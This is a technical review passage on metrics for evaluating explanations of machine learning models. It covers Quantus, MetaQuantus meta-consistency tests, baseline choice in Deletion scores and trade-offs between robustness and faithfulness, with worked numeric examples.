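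Within a category, a higher score can also be better on one metric and worse on another. For example, entropy and the Gini index are both complexity metrics, but a concise explanation has a low entropy and a high Gini index. Hedström and colleagues tell users to check each metric's documentation for such differences. Someone who averages a category's scores without checking could rate the wrong explanations highly.

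### Using the library

A user gives Quantus a trained model, a batch of labelled inputs, and the explanations to score. Saved heatmaps are enough for a complexity metric, but a robustness metric needs new explanations for altered inputs, so the user must also supply the explanation method as a function that Quantus can run.

For a larger comparison, the user lists several metrics and several methods, and Quantus averages each metric over the inputs. It treats each setting of a metric as a separate metric, so a user could run max-sensitivity with both 10 and 20 random neighbors to see how much the number of samples matters.

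Hedström and colleagues demonstrate the library on photographs from ImageNet with four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (a version of SHAP that uses gradients) and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the input and the model's weights. They first show the heatmaps side by side, which is not enough to tell which method is best. They then compare the methods' scores on several criteria, and finally test how the ranking in one faithfulness test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. This last comparison is particularly useful because, if one method scores higher when pixels are replaced with black and another when they are replaced with random colors, reporting only one of these tests does not establish which method is more faithful.

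Scores can also differ between versions of the library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 changed the default way of scaling attributions because the old default treated positive and negative values differently. Version 0.4.2 fixed a problem in the max-sensitivity code. The developers ask users to note which version they used.

Metrics with the same name can also have different formulas. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compute effective complexity by running the model, but in the Quantus description it is the number of attributions whose size exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, explanation D would score 1 under that description, the best possible score for an explanation that names anything, instead of the 3 or 4 it gets from the original formula.

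The Quantus guidelines acknowledge that such differences are likely. The metrics' inventors have not checked the library's versions, and the original papers often lack code, settings or a mathematical definition.

The guidelines also warn that most metrics, even those that seem objective, depend on what a user expects of an explanation. Localization metrics assume that the model should use the outlined object. Robustness metrics assume that two inputs that look alike to people should have similar explanations, although the model may process them differently. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several types of data, places all six Quantus categories under "objective evaluation". This is accurate in that a program can calculate the scores, but people still chose which explanations should score well.

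Another choice is whether an explanation should describe the model or the data. Suppose a bank's records include monthly salary and yearly income, and its model uses only salary. A faithful explanation gives income no importance. If the bank trains the model again, the new model might use income instead, and a faithful explanation would then give salary no importance. The explanation method would have described both models correctly, though an observer could conclude that it is unstable. The applicant may prefer an explanation that gives importance to her earnings, whichever column the model used.

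### Four properties from the research literature

Subhash and colleagues started from papers rather than software, picking out those on explainability from five years of ICML and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences. They followed the references in these papers, listed the terms for properties of explanations and searched for each term on Google Scholar. They kept the properties that a mathematical formula can describe, which they call computational properties. The terms were inconsistent, and what one paper called "robustness" others called "stability" or even "fidelity".

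They then rewrote the formulas in one notation and gave the number of the original equation beside each. In this notation, f is the model, E(f, x) is its explanation for input x, x₀ is the set of baseline values, and S is the set of features that keep their real values while the others are set to their baseline values. The common notation makes it easy to compare metrics of the same property, such as max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate.

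The notation covers feature attributions, examples chosen from the data, and explanations that are themselves functions, such as a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. A tree makes its own predictions, so researchers can measure its faithfulness by how often its predictions match the network's. Because a list of attributions makes no predictions, researchers commonly keep only the features ranked as important and run the original model on those.

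Almost all the formulas fell into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Subhash and colleagues call these "properties" rather than "evaluation metrics" because they think the real evaluation is how well an explanation helps someone do a task.

### Homogeneity

Homogeneity is the extent to which explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs. It could apply to any property, such as robustness, but the existing formulas all concern faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues take these formulas from Balagopalan and others, who studied whether explanations are fair to different groups of people.

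Suppose a bank explains its loan model with a short list of rules, and we measure how often the rules and the model give the same decision. The groups in this example are the same size.

| Applicants | Agreement between rules and model |
|---|---|
| City | 95% |
| Town | 90% |
| Rural | 70% |
| All | 85% |

There are two ways to turn these numbers into one score:

Maximum gap = max over groups g of (agreement for all applicants − agreement for group g)

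Mean gap = average over pairs of groups of the absolute difference in agreement

The maximum gap is 85 − 70, or 15 percentage points. The pairs differ by 5, 20 and 25 points, so the mean gap is about 16.7. Lower is better for both. Subhash and colleagues also allow an error rate in place of agreement, but then the subtraction in the maximum gap has to be reversed. Otherwise the formula measures the gap for the group with the most faithful explanations instead of the least.

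An average over all applicants can hide this kind of problem. If only 2% of the applicants were rural and the rest were split equally between city and town, overall agreement would be 92%. But the rules would still lead to a different decision from the model's for 30% of the rural applicants, so they could not be the reason for the model's decisions in those cases.

Homogeneity has the same weakness as robustness, since an explanation that is equally bad for every group gets a perfect score. For example, rules that agree with the model for 60% of every group have no gap. The bank could also close the gap in the table by making its explanations worse for city and town applicants. Balagopalan and others assume smaller gaps are better, but they point to evidence that equalizing performance across groups can leave people worse off overall.

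### Matching properties to tasks

Subhash and colleagues want to use properties to connect explanation methods with the tasks people need them for. If a hospital knows which properties its doctors need, it can score many methods on them and run expensive studies with people only on the most promising ones.

Their loan applicant and protein scientist differ in how long an explanation they will read and in which errors are worse for them. The applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because she may spend years changing a feature that doesn't affect the decision. The scientist can rule out false positives herself, so a false negative is worse for her.

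In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 affect the output and feature 4 does not. Explanation A gives importance to features 1 and 2, so it has no false positives but leaves out feature 3. Explanation B gives importance to all four, so it leaves nothing out but has one false positive, feature 4. On this basis, A is better for the applicant and B for the scientist. Faithfulness Correlation cannot capture this difference, since it is 0.92 for A and undefined for B. Someone who decides that a task needs "faithfulness" therefore still has to choose a formula that penalizes the more harmful kind of error.

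The proposal mainly lacks evidence about which tasks need which properties. The loan and protein examples are plausible, but they are not experiments. Subhash and colleagues cite Narayanan and others' experiments with aliens and medicines as a sign that complex explanations make it harder to verify a model's answer. But complexity mainly affected people's speed in those experiments, not their accuracy, so the results link complexity to effort more than to mistakes.

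According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that computed scores work best after studies with people have confirmed that a type of model is understandable. Subhash and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, propose computing properties before running such studies. The two positions are compatible if researchers first run studies with people to learn which properties matter for a type of explanation and a task, then use the scores to screen new methods of that type. Without the initial studies, screening could eliminate a method that would have helped people.

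### How the categories and properties correspond

| Quantus | Subhash and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Subhash and colleagues include measures for explanations that make their own predictions |
| Robustness | Robustness | Almost none |
| Complexity | Complexity | Subhash and colleagues include rules and functions |
| Randomization | Sensitivity to changes in the model or its labels | Not a separate property for Subhash and colleagues |
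| Localization | None of its own | Subhash and colleagues put image localization under faithfulness |
| Axiomatic | None of its own | Completeness seems closest to faithfulness |
| None | Homogeneity | Quantus could supply the scores for each group, but has no metric for the gap |

The randomization row shows a problem with treating all sensitivity as one property. Subhash and colleagues write that a good explanation should be minimally sensitive to changes in the input, the model's parameters or its labels, but later they call sensitivity to labels desirable because it makes an explanation more faithful. Both statements can be right about different changes. If a tiny change to the weights barely affects the model's behavior, the explanation should stay much the same, but if random numbers replace all the weights, it should change completely. Quantus avoids the problem by separating robustness,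 where a large change in the explanation is bad, from randomization, where it is good.

Quantus also separates localization from faithfulness, which seems right because a faithful heatmap need not lie on the object. Subhash and colleagues discuss object localization in an appendix on faithfulness metrics for images, but one of the formulas there uses only the classifier's labels, so as written it scores the classifier rather than the explanation.

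Another metric in the appendix, by Dabkowski and Gal, does belong under faithfulness. It crops the photograph as tightly as possible around the region that the explanation marks as important, then runs the model on the crop:

Score = log(share of the image kept) − log(probability of the correct class)

Lower scores are better, and crops smaller than 5% of the image count as 5%. A crop with 20% of the image and a probability of 0.90 scores −1.50, while one with 50% and a probability of 0.95 scores −0.64. The metric favors small regions that the model can still classify, so it needs no human-drawn outline and measures conciseness as well as faithfulness.

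Neither classification has a separate category for similarity to human explanations. Quantus covers it only through localization metrics, and some of these do not use human judgments about where an object is. Focus, for example, arranges photographs from different classes in a mosaic, so it needs only their labels. Quantus has no category for comparing explanations with words people have marked or ratings they have given.

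Subhash and colleagues leave human similarity out of their four properties because they consider only computational ones. They discuss human-centric properties separately, including how well an explanation fits the user's own mental picture and whether it encourages the right amount of reliance on the model. They argue that only user studies can truly measure these. Some metrics for human similarity do not fit neatly into either group. A program can compute token F1, for example, but only after people have marked the words.

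They go further and call plausibility and convincingness "non-properties". An explanation may look implausible because the method misrepresents the model, in which case the problem is low faithfulness. Or the model may really rely on something strange, in which case the explanation is useful because it reveals this. Neither case is a reason to make explanations more plausible for its own sake. They also argue that an explanation should inform users about the model, and that persuading users is a different task. This fits the earlier conclusion that similarity to human explanations is better suited to checking models than to ranking explanation methods.

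One metric in their paper has a misleading name in this context. Alignment, from Etmann and others, is the size of the product of the input and its gradient explanation, divided by the length of the explanation:

Alignment = |x · E| / ‖E‖

For an input of (3, 4), a gradient of (3, 4) gives an alignment of 5 and a gradient of (4, −3) gives 0. The metric measures how much the heatmap resembles the image, not a person's explanation. Subhash and colleagues include it in a discussion of making explanations robust by making models robust.

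### Two broader reviews

Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations, using 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, one in three evaluated it only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five ran a study with users. These figures support Hedström and colleagues' complaint that researchers often judge heatmaps by eye.

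Their classification has twelve properties: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. Subhash and colleagues say they reduced the twelve to four by comparing the mathematical definitions. This works well for some properties. Correctness corresponds to faithfulness, continuity to robustness and compactness to low complexity. But coherence concerns agreement with what people already know, and controllability concerns whether a user can influence the explanation. Neither fits any of the four, so the shorter list covers less.

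Subhash and colleagues criticize Nauta and colleagues for leaving out fairness, safety and privacy. Homogeneity addresses fairness. They mention privacy only briefly, noting that a detailed explanation may leak information about people in the training data and that privacy researchers already have their own metrics.

*Unifying VXAI* is larger and more recent. Its authors considered 1,459 papers, kept 362 that had proposed a metric or a variant of one, and combined the metrics into 41 groups. They sort these groups by seven desirable properties:

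- parsimony, or conciseness
- plausibility, which they define as agreement with human expectations
- coverage, whether there is an explanation for every case
- fidelity, or faithfulness
- continuity, whether similar inputs have similar explanations
- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency, the time and resources needed

Distinguishing continuity from consistency is useful for methods that are themselves random, such as LIME and SmoothGrad. Neither Quantus nor Subhash and colleagues make this distinction.

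*Unifying VXAI* also accepts plausibility, a goal that Subhash and colleagues reject, but it does not treat a plausible heatmap as evidence of faithfulness. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a goal that concerns the reader belongs on the same list as faithfulness.

Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 directly address fidelity, more than any other property, followed by 12 for plausibility. The group with the most sources, 119, tests explanations on annotated or synthetic datasets. It combines synthetic tasks with comparisons to human outlines, although the two test rather different things.

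The review also classifies metrics by how much they interfere with the model or data. Metrics at the lowest level use only the explanation and the input. The next three levels are for metrics that need the model's output, metrics that change the input, and metrics that change the model. Metrics at the highest level require specially designed data or models. Nearly all the metrics for conciseness and plausibility are in the lowest two levels, but every metric for continuity requires changing the input or the model.

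Only the lowest three levels can assess an explanation in the setting where someone will use it. The upper two, which include the randomization tests, assess the method under altered conditions.

Of the 41 groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, but researchers have used only two with explanations written in ordinary language. Another 15 could be adapted to such text, according to the review. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so scores are mostly useful for comparing methods.

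## MetaQuantus, a test of the metrics themselves

Two metrics of the same property can give opposite results. Hedström and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits pasted onto small photographs and explained its predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They scored the three methods with Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. Plain gradients came first on one metric and last on the other, so a researcher who used only one metric could easily have picked the wrong method.

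MetaQuantus, Hedström and colleagues' software for testing metrics, checks whether a metric's scores are consistent. The scores should hardly change when small noise doesn't affect the network's prediction (noise resilience), and should change a lot when heavy noise ruins the input or the network (adversary reactivity).

Noise resilience depends on how much a metric's score changes, whereas the robustness of an explanation depends on how much the heatmap changes. If noise moves a heatmap from a dog's head to its tail, the explanation is not robust, but its Relevance Mass Accuracy could be 0.80 both times because the head and tail are both inside the dog's outline. Conversely, if the heatmap stays the same but Faithfulness Correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because the second run used different random subsets of pixels, the explanation is robust but the metric is not noise-resilient.

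### How the test works

1. Explain the network's predictions for a set of images with several methods, and score every explanation with the metric.
2. Add minor noise, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Run the explanation methods and the metric again, and repeat this several times with new noise.
3. Do the same with disruptive noise, which changes the predicted class.
4. Compare the scores from before and after the noise.

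The noise can go into the input or the network. For images, Hedström and colleagues suggest adding a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel as minor noise, and one between 0 and 1 as disruptive noise. For the network, they multiply every weight by a random number centered on 1, with a spread of 0.001 for minor noise and 2 for disruptive noise.

The comparison in step 4 produces four numbers between 0 and 1. Two of them measure intra-consistency, which is whether a metric's scores shift as a group. They come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each image's score by size and checks whether the increases and decreases balance out. Its p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the noise were equally likely to raise or lower a score. A low p-value indicates that the scores have shifted.

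- Minor noise: the average p-value over the repetitions.
- Disruptive noise: 1 minus the average p-value.

The other two measure inter-consistency, which concerns the order of the scores.

- Minor noise: the share of explanation methods that keep their rank, averaged over the images. If a metric gives three methods 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 for an image, their ranks are 2, 1 and 3. If the scores after the noise are 0.76, 0.74 and 0.66, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Only the third method has kept its rank, so the result is 1/3.
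- Disruptive noise: the share of explanations whose score gets worse.

The meta-consistency score is the average of the four numbers, and higher is better. For example, the Gini index, which MetaQuantus lists as Sparseness, had these results on ImageNet photographs with noise in the input:

Meta-consistency = (0.519 + 0.745 + 0.870 + 0.653) / 4 = 0.697

With noise in the weights it scored 0.575, and the average of the two tests is 0.636.

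### Results for ten metrics

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five Quantus categories, leaving out the axiomatic category because they considered its tests ambiguous. They used four image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (fMNIST), digits on photographic backgrounds (cMNIST) and ImageNet. They used small convolutional networks for the first two collections and deeper ones, ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, for the others. The metrics ranked six explanation methods on the three smaller collections and three methods on ImageNet.

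The table shows the ImageNet results. The first five columns of numbers are for noise in the input, and the last averages the input and weight tests.

| Metric | Scores similar after minor noise | Scores different after disruption | Same ranks after minor noise | Worse scores after disruption | Meta-consistency | Average of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.518 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.574 | 0.623 | 0.698 |
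| Layer-by-layer randomization | 0.454 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.720 | 0.762 | 0.697 |
| Gini index | 0.519 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.653 | 0.697 | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.565 | 0.630 | 0.916 | 0.431 | 0.635 | 0.615 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.507 | 0.593 | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Random Logit Test | 0.481 | 0.631 | 0.939 | 0.524 | 0.644 | 0.604 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.570 | 0.619 | 0.580 |
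| Entropy | 0.170 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.225 | 0.590 | 0.562 |
| Pointing Game | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.903 | 0.196 | 0.591 | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.480 |

No metric scores close to 1. The averages have standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.10 over three repetitions, so most of the ranking in the last column is uncertain. The gap between the two faithfulness metrics, 0.698 and 0.480, is large enough to take seriously.

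Across the four collections, the robustness and randomization categories scored highest and complexity scored lowest. The differences are modest, with the published scores averaging about 0.66 for robustness and 0.56 for complexity. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the robustness and randomization metrics do well because their own calculations already include random changes. They did not find complexity's low score surprising, since entropy and the Gini index are such simple calculations.

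The localization metrics reacted weakly to disruption. With disruptive noise in the input, the Pointing Game's score got worse in only 20% of cases on ImageNet and 11% on MNIST. Hedström and colleagues blame the size of the masks, which on MNIST are boxes around the digits that cover about 35% of the image and sometimes as much as 64%. If a box covers 64%, a heatmap that peaks at a random point still scores a hit 64% of the time. On cMNIST the boxes cover only 25%, and the Pointing Game's score got worse in 53% of cases.

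This explanation seems right for noise in the input, although cMNIST also has different backgrounds and a different network. It does not explain the results for noise in the weights, where the Pointing Game's score on cMNIST got worse in only 0.1% of cases, even though the boxes were the same small ones. The heatmaps may still have followed the outline of the digit after the weights changed, which is the problem that randomization tests are meant to find.

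The faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods least consistently. Among six methods on MNIST, Pixel-Flipping kept about 30% of the ranks after minor noise and Faithfulness Correlation kept 19%. Hedström and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that these metrics are sensitive to their settings. They still advise against dropping faithfulness, because it gives information about the model that a simple complexity formula cannot. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) similarly concludes that faithfulness metrics should not be the only criterion, citing evidence that they can be statistically unreliable.

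This instability affects the ranking for a single image. Researchers who compare explanation methods usually average scores over hundreds of images, which partly cancels out random errors. A metric could therefore be too noisy to choose the best explanation for one loan applicant but still find the method that is best on average.

Hedström and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with two transformer networks and found similar patterns for the localization and complexity metrics, but all their experiments used image classifiers. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that many metrics were designed for images, so researchers need to study separately how well they suit complex tables. For instance, a table of loan applications has no obvious equivalent of a mask around an object.

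### What the scores mean

The intra-consistency value for minor noise is hard to interpret. If the noise raises some scores and lowers others at random, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even a metric with no problem should average about 0.5. In the ImageNet table, eight of the ten metrics have values between 0.45 and 0.57. The Pointing Game's value is higher, probably because its score for an image is either 0 or 1 and minor noise rarely changes it.

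A metric that reacts perfectly to disruption and always keeps its ranking would then have a meta-consistency of (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.88. A metric can get closer to 1 only if its scores stay the same or their changes happen to balance almost exactly.

The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the changes. If the scores of ten images all rise by 0.0001, the p-value is 0.002, which counts as a serious failure even though the change is too small to matter. If the ten scores instead move randomly up or down by about 0.3, the p-value will usually be much higher.

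This may be why entropy did so badly. On MNIST, its intra-consistency after minor noise was only 0.009, even though the noise didn't change how it ranked the methods on any image. The most likely reason is that noise slightly raises the entropy on nearly all images, for example by giving a little importance to pixels that had none. This wouldn't matter to a researcher who wants to rank methods by conciseness.

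Hedström and colleagues checked MetaQuantus with two fake metrics that ignore the model and the explanation. One always repeats the same scores, and the other draws random numbers from one range before the noise and from a different range after it. Each failed at least one part of the test, as intended. Neither resembles a metric whose scores vary randomly around the same average, so the check does not address the problem with p-values.

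A metric that returned new random numbers from the same range every time would score about 0.5 on both intra-consistency measures. With three methods, each would keep its rank a third of the time by chance, and about half the scores would get worse after disruption. The table compares these expected scores with those of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. It also compares the Pointing Game on MNIST with the fake metric that always repeats its scores.

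| | Scores similar after minor noise | Scores different after disruption | Same ranks after minor noise | Worse scores after disruption | Meta-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (expected) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, input noise | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness Correlation, weight noise | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
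| Same scores every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pointing Game, weight noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

On ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation was barely distinguishable from random numbers, and a metric that ignores everything would have had a higher meta-consistency. This is much stronger evidence against it, at least with these settings, than the figure of 0.480 alone. It reacted to disruption on MNIST, where the number for different scores was about 0.90. Part of that difference may come from the number of images, since the Wilcoxon test detects a shift more easily with MNIST's 1,024 images than with ImageNet's 206, which the researchers processed in batches of 50.

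The table also shows why the four numbers are more useful than their average. The Pointing Game and Faithfulness Correlation have similar averages, but the Pointing Game hardly reacts to anything, while Faithfulness Correlation varies almost at random. The probability that an explanation method keeps its rank by chance is 1/3 with three methods and 1/6 with six, so the ImageNet scores are not directly comparable with those for the smaller collections. But Hedström and colleagues tried sets of two, three and four methods and found that the choice had limited influence on the overall score.

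### Should a ruined model have worse explanations?

MetaQuantus assumes that explanations should score worse after disruption. But the explanation method runs again on the disrupted network, and it may explain that network well.

If a linear model outputs 3a + b + 2c, where a, b and c are all 1 and the baseline value is 0, multiplying each weight by its input gives the attributions 3, 1 and 2. These are exactly the drops in output from removing each feature, so the Faithfulness Correlation is 1. If the weights change to −2, 5 and 1, the attributions and the drops both become −2, 5 and 1, and the correlation is still 1. Both scores are correct because the explanation describes each model perfectly, but MetaQuantus would give the metric 0 on both disruption numbers.

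Something similar seems to have happened with max-sensitivity. On ImageNet, disruptive noise in the weights shifted its scores so clearly that the number for different scores was 1.000, but the scores got worse in only 2% of cases. Explanations of the ruined network nearly always scored as at least as robust as those of the original, and max-sensitivity may have measured this correctly.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their argument for expecting worse scores assumes an ideal metric and an explanation already about as good as its method can produce. They accept that these assumptions may not hold in practice and do not expect real metrics to score close to 1 on this measure.

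They also stress that a reliable metric need not be valid, since it may not measure the property it is named after. An extreme example is a "metric" that ignores the explanation and returns the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Minor noise would hardly change this probability, and disruptive noise would nearly always lower it, because disruptive noise by definition makes the network predict another class. All explanation methods would tie, so their ranking would never change. Its meta-consistency would be around 0.88, higher than that of any of the ten metrics on ImageNet.

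Judging validity requires an argument about what a metric measures. *Unifying VXAI* made such judgments when it excluded four metrics for being conceptually flawed or not fitting any of its desirable properties. MetaQuantus is more useful for finding problems than for approving metrics. The near-random results for Faithfulness Correlation are a good reason to distrust its scores for single images, but high meta-consistency is only weak evidence in a metric's favor.

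### Whether metrics in one category measure the same thing

Tomsett and others found that metrics' scores depended heavily on details such as whether pixels were replaced with black or with random noise, and whether the most or least important pixels were replaced first. Gevaert and colleagues built on this work by correlating the scores of different metrics, and found that the metrics seemed to measure different underlying properties, even when designed for the same purpose.

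Removing pixels in order from most to least important tests the top of an explanation's ranking, while the reverse order tests the bottom. An explanation that identified the three most important pixels but ranked the rest at random would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Hedström and colleagues compared metrics by correlating each metric's four MetaQuantus numbers with those of the others. They found that metrics in the same category were more alike than metrics in different categories, although the correlations varied a lot. This result is more favorable than that of earlier work, and they attribute the difference to MetaQuantus considering several aspects of a metric's performance.

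Two faithfulness metrics can be equally consistent, with similar MetaQuantus numbers, and still give their highest scores to different explanations. To find out whether they rate the same explanations as faithful, researchers have to compare the scores themselves, as Gevaert and colleagues did.

The same problem arises when researchers use MetaQuantus to choose a metric's settings. Hedström and colleagues tried Faithfulness Correlation with 12 combinations of baseline value (black, random or average) and subset size (from 28 to 128). The average value with subsets of 102 did best, but the differences were small. The settings are therefore about equally consistent, but they could still rank explanation methods differently.

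### The choice of baseline value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the baseline value changes the ranking of methods. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs using Deletion, a metric that works like Pixel-Flipping. Across their experiments they used 11 baselines, including random noise, black, the average color, shuffled pixels and images that keep only some of the original's coarse or fine detail. The ranking changed so much that someone could choose a baseline to make a favored method look good.

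They also proved that this happens with linear models. If the metric replaces removed features with zero, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and two methods that cover parts of the input get the best possible Deletion scores. If it
 instead adds random noise to the features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5.

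| | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when zero replaces the feature | 3 | 5 |
| Average change when we add a random number between 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |

With zero as the baseline, b is more important, which agrees with the gradient multiplied by the input. With added noise, a is more important, which agrees with the plain gradient. Both results are correct. The first measures how much each feature's current value contributes compared with zero, and the second measures how much the output responds to a small change in each feature. More images or more careful sampling would not make them agree, so a researcher has to decide which one the explanation should describe.

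A loan applicant with b = 5 would find the first useful if she wants to know what her debt contributed compared with having none, and the second more useful if she can pay off only a little of it.

Picard and colleagues also examined Insertion, the reverse of Deletion. It starts from an image consisting entirely of the baseline and adds the most important pixels first, so a good explanation makes the network's score rise quickly. The ranking of methods was much more stable than with Deletion. However, about 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, while most of the Deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Picard and colleagues conclude that Insertion mainly reflects how the network handles strange images. Its stability is therefore poor evidence that it measures faithfulness.

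A good baseline should remove information without making the image strange, but they found that the existing baselines that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. They measured the information left in an image by the size of the network's output scores, and strangeness by the distance to the most similar training image in the network's internal representation. Even when an image consisted only of the baseline, the network often predicted some class with confidence, so black or grey pixels do not necessarily work as missing information.

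Filling the gap with a generative model can put the evidence back. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and a faithful explanation marks the snow as important. The generative model will probably replace the snow with more snow, because that fits the rest of the picture. The network's prediction then stays the same, and the metric wrongly counts the snow as unimportant.

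Picard and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of the training photographs. This gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, although the search may not find the best image. Such a baseline is a sensible definition of missing information for a network, but it does not settle the choice in the linear example, where a researcher may want to know about small changes instead of missing features.

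*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting on metrics, which could make such dependence on the baseline easier to see. Researchers would summarize how sensitive and stable a metric is and how it correlates with related metrics. If the metrics disagree, the researchers would state which property they prioritize and why.

### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

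A score can also be hard to interpret because some predictions are easier to explain than others. The same Pixel-Flipping score might be excellent for one photograph and average for another. Researchers often check this by comparing an explanation with a random one, but the result depends on which random explanation they draw, and drawing many takes time.

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use the reverse of the explanation instead. The feature with the highest attribution swaps values with the one that has the lowest, the second highest swaps with the second lowest, and so on. The attributions 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. Then:

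Quality Gap Estimate = score of the explanation − score of its reverse

For metrics where higher is better, a gap well above zero means the explanation is better than most alternatives for that prediction, and a gap near zero means it is about average.

In the four-feature example, Pixel-Flipping gives explanation A an area of 0.25, where lower is better. When the features are removed in the opposite order, the output starts at 1.00 and is 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 and 0 after the successive removals, so the area is 0.75. The gap is −0.50, the best possible for this model. If removing any feature lowered the output by the same amount, every order would have an area of 0.50 and every gap would be zero, which is correct because no ranking would be better than another.

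Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the method on two small tables with 9 and 10 features, where they could score every possible order of the features (3,628,800 orders for 10 features). The gap ranked 85% of pairs of explanations the same way as the original Pixel-Flipping score. Comparing with random explanations took more than six of them to do as well, while the gap needs only one extra score. The gap also did better than comparing with a single random explanation on text and photographs.

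They then ran MetaQuantus on both versions. In one test, Pixel-Flipping had a meta-consistency of 0.579 with a random comparison and 0.801 with the reverse. The improvement came mainly from a better reaction to disruption. This makes sense because the order of the features matters much less in a network that has learned nothing. In one untrained network, the standard deviation of Pixel-Flipping scores across all possible explanations was only 0.001, compared with 0.191 in the trained one, so the gap would shrink almost to zero. The two localization metrics they tested hardly improved.

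The gap has the same faults as the metric it uses. Eiras-Franco and colleagues consider the gap successful when it preserves the original ranking, so if black pixels make Pixel-Flipping favor the wrong method, the gap will tend to favor it too.

It also gave almost no advantage with Faithfulness Correlation, where agreement with the original ranking rose by less than 0.01. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this to the metric's instability, since it can return very different scores for the same input on different runs. Subtracting one noisy score from another does not remove the noise. Drawing more random subsets for each score would address the noise more directly, and running the metric several times on an unchanged input would show how many subsets are enough.

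## Where the criteria conflict and where they agree

Two criteria conflict if an explanation can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. A method that scores well on robustness and badly on faithfulness does not show a conflict, since another method might score well on both. In the four-feature example, explanation A is both more concise and more faithful than C. Subhash and colleagues write that no single explanation will have all the desirable properties, but only some of the conflicts between criteria have been proved. Others have only turned up in experiments, and a few are assumptions.

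### Robustness and faithfulness

The function f(x) = |x| shows how robustness to noise can conflict with faithfulness, even with a single feature. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The gradient method uses the slope as the explanation, so the explanation is −1 at x = −0.02 and 1 at x = 0.02. It changes by 2, although the inputs are only 0.04 apart and the output is 0.02 at both. If faithfulness means matching the slope, every faithful explanation has to make this jump, so none can be robust to noise near zero.

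SmoothGrad reduces the jump by averaging the slopes at nearby points. With a window of 0.1 on either side, the points around 0.02 run from −0.08 to 0.12. The slope is −1 at 40% of them and 1 at 60%, so the average is 0.2. The averaged slope is x/0.1 for any x within 0.1 of zero. Moving from 0.02 to −0.02 now changes the explanation by only 0.4, but the averaged slope at 0.02 is 0.2, while the true slope there is 1.

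The averaged slope therefore predicts the effect of tiny changes in x poorly, but it predicts the effect of larger changes better than the true slope does. The table gives the infidelity of both slopes at x = 0.02, when x is equally likely to move up or down by a fixed step.

| Explanation at x = 0.02 | Change when x moves to −0.02 | Infidelity, steps of 0.01 | Infidelity, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
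| True slope, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0128 |
| Averaged slope, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.000064 | 0.0064 |

Steps of 0.1 move x to 0.12 or −0.08, and the output rises by 0.10 or 0.06 respectively. A slope of 1 predicts a rise of 0.10 for the first step and a fall of 0.10 for the second, so it is right for the first but off by 0.16 for the second. A slope of 0.2 is off by 0.08 for both, which halves the average squared error to the lowest any slope can achieve.

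Yeh and colleagues prove that which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on the alterations used to compute it. If the alterations change one feature at a time and shrink towards zero, the best explanation is the gradient. For larger, varied alterations, it is a kind of weighted average of Integrated Gradients, similar to the way SmoothGrad averages gradients.

### What the proofs about smoothing assume

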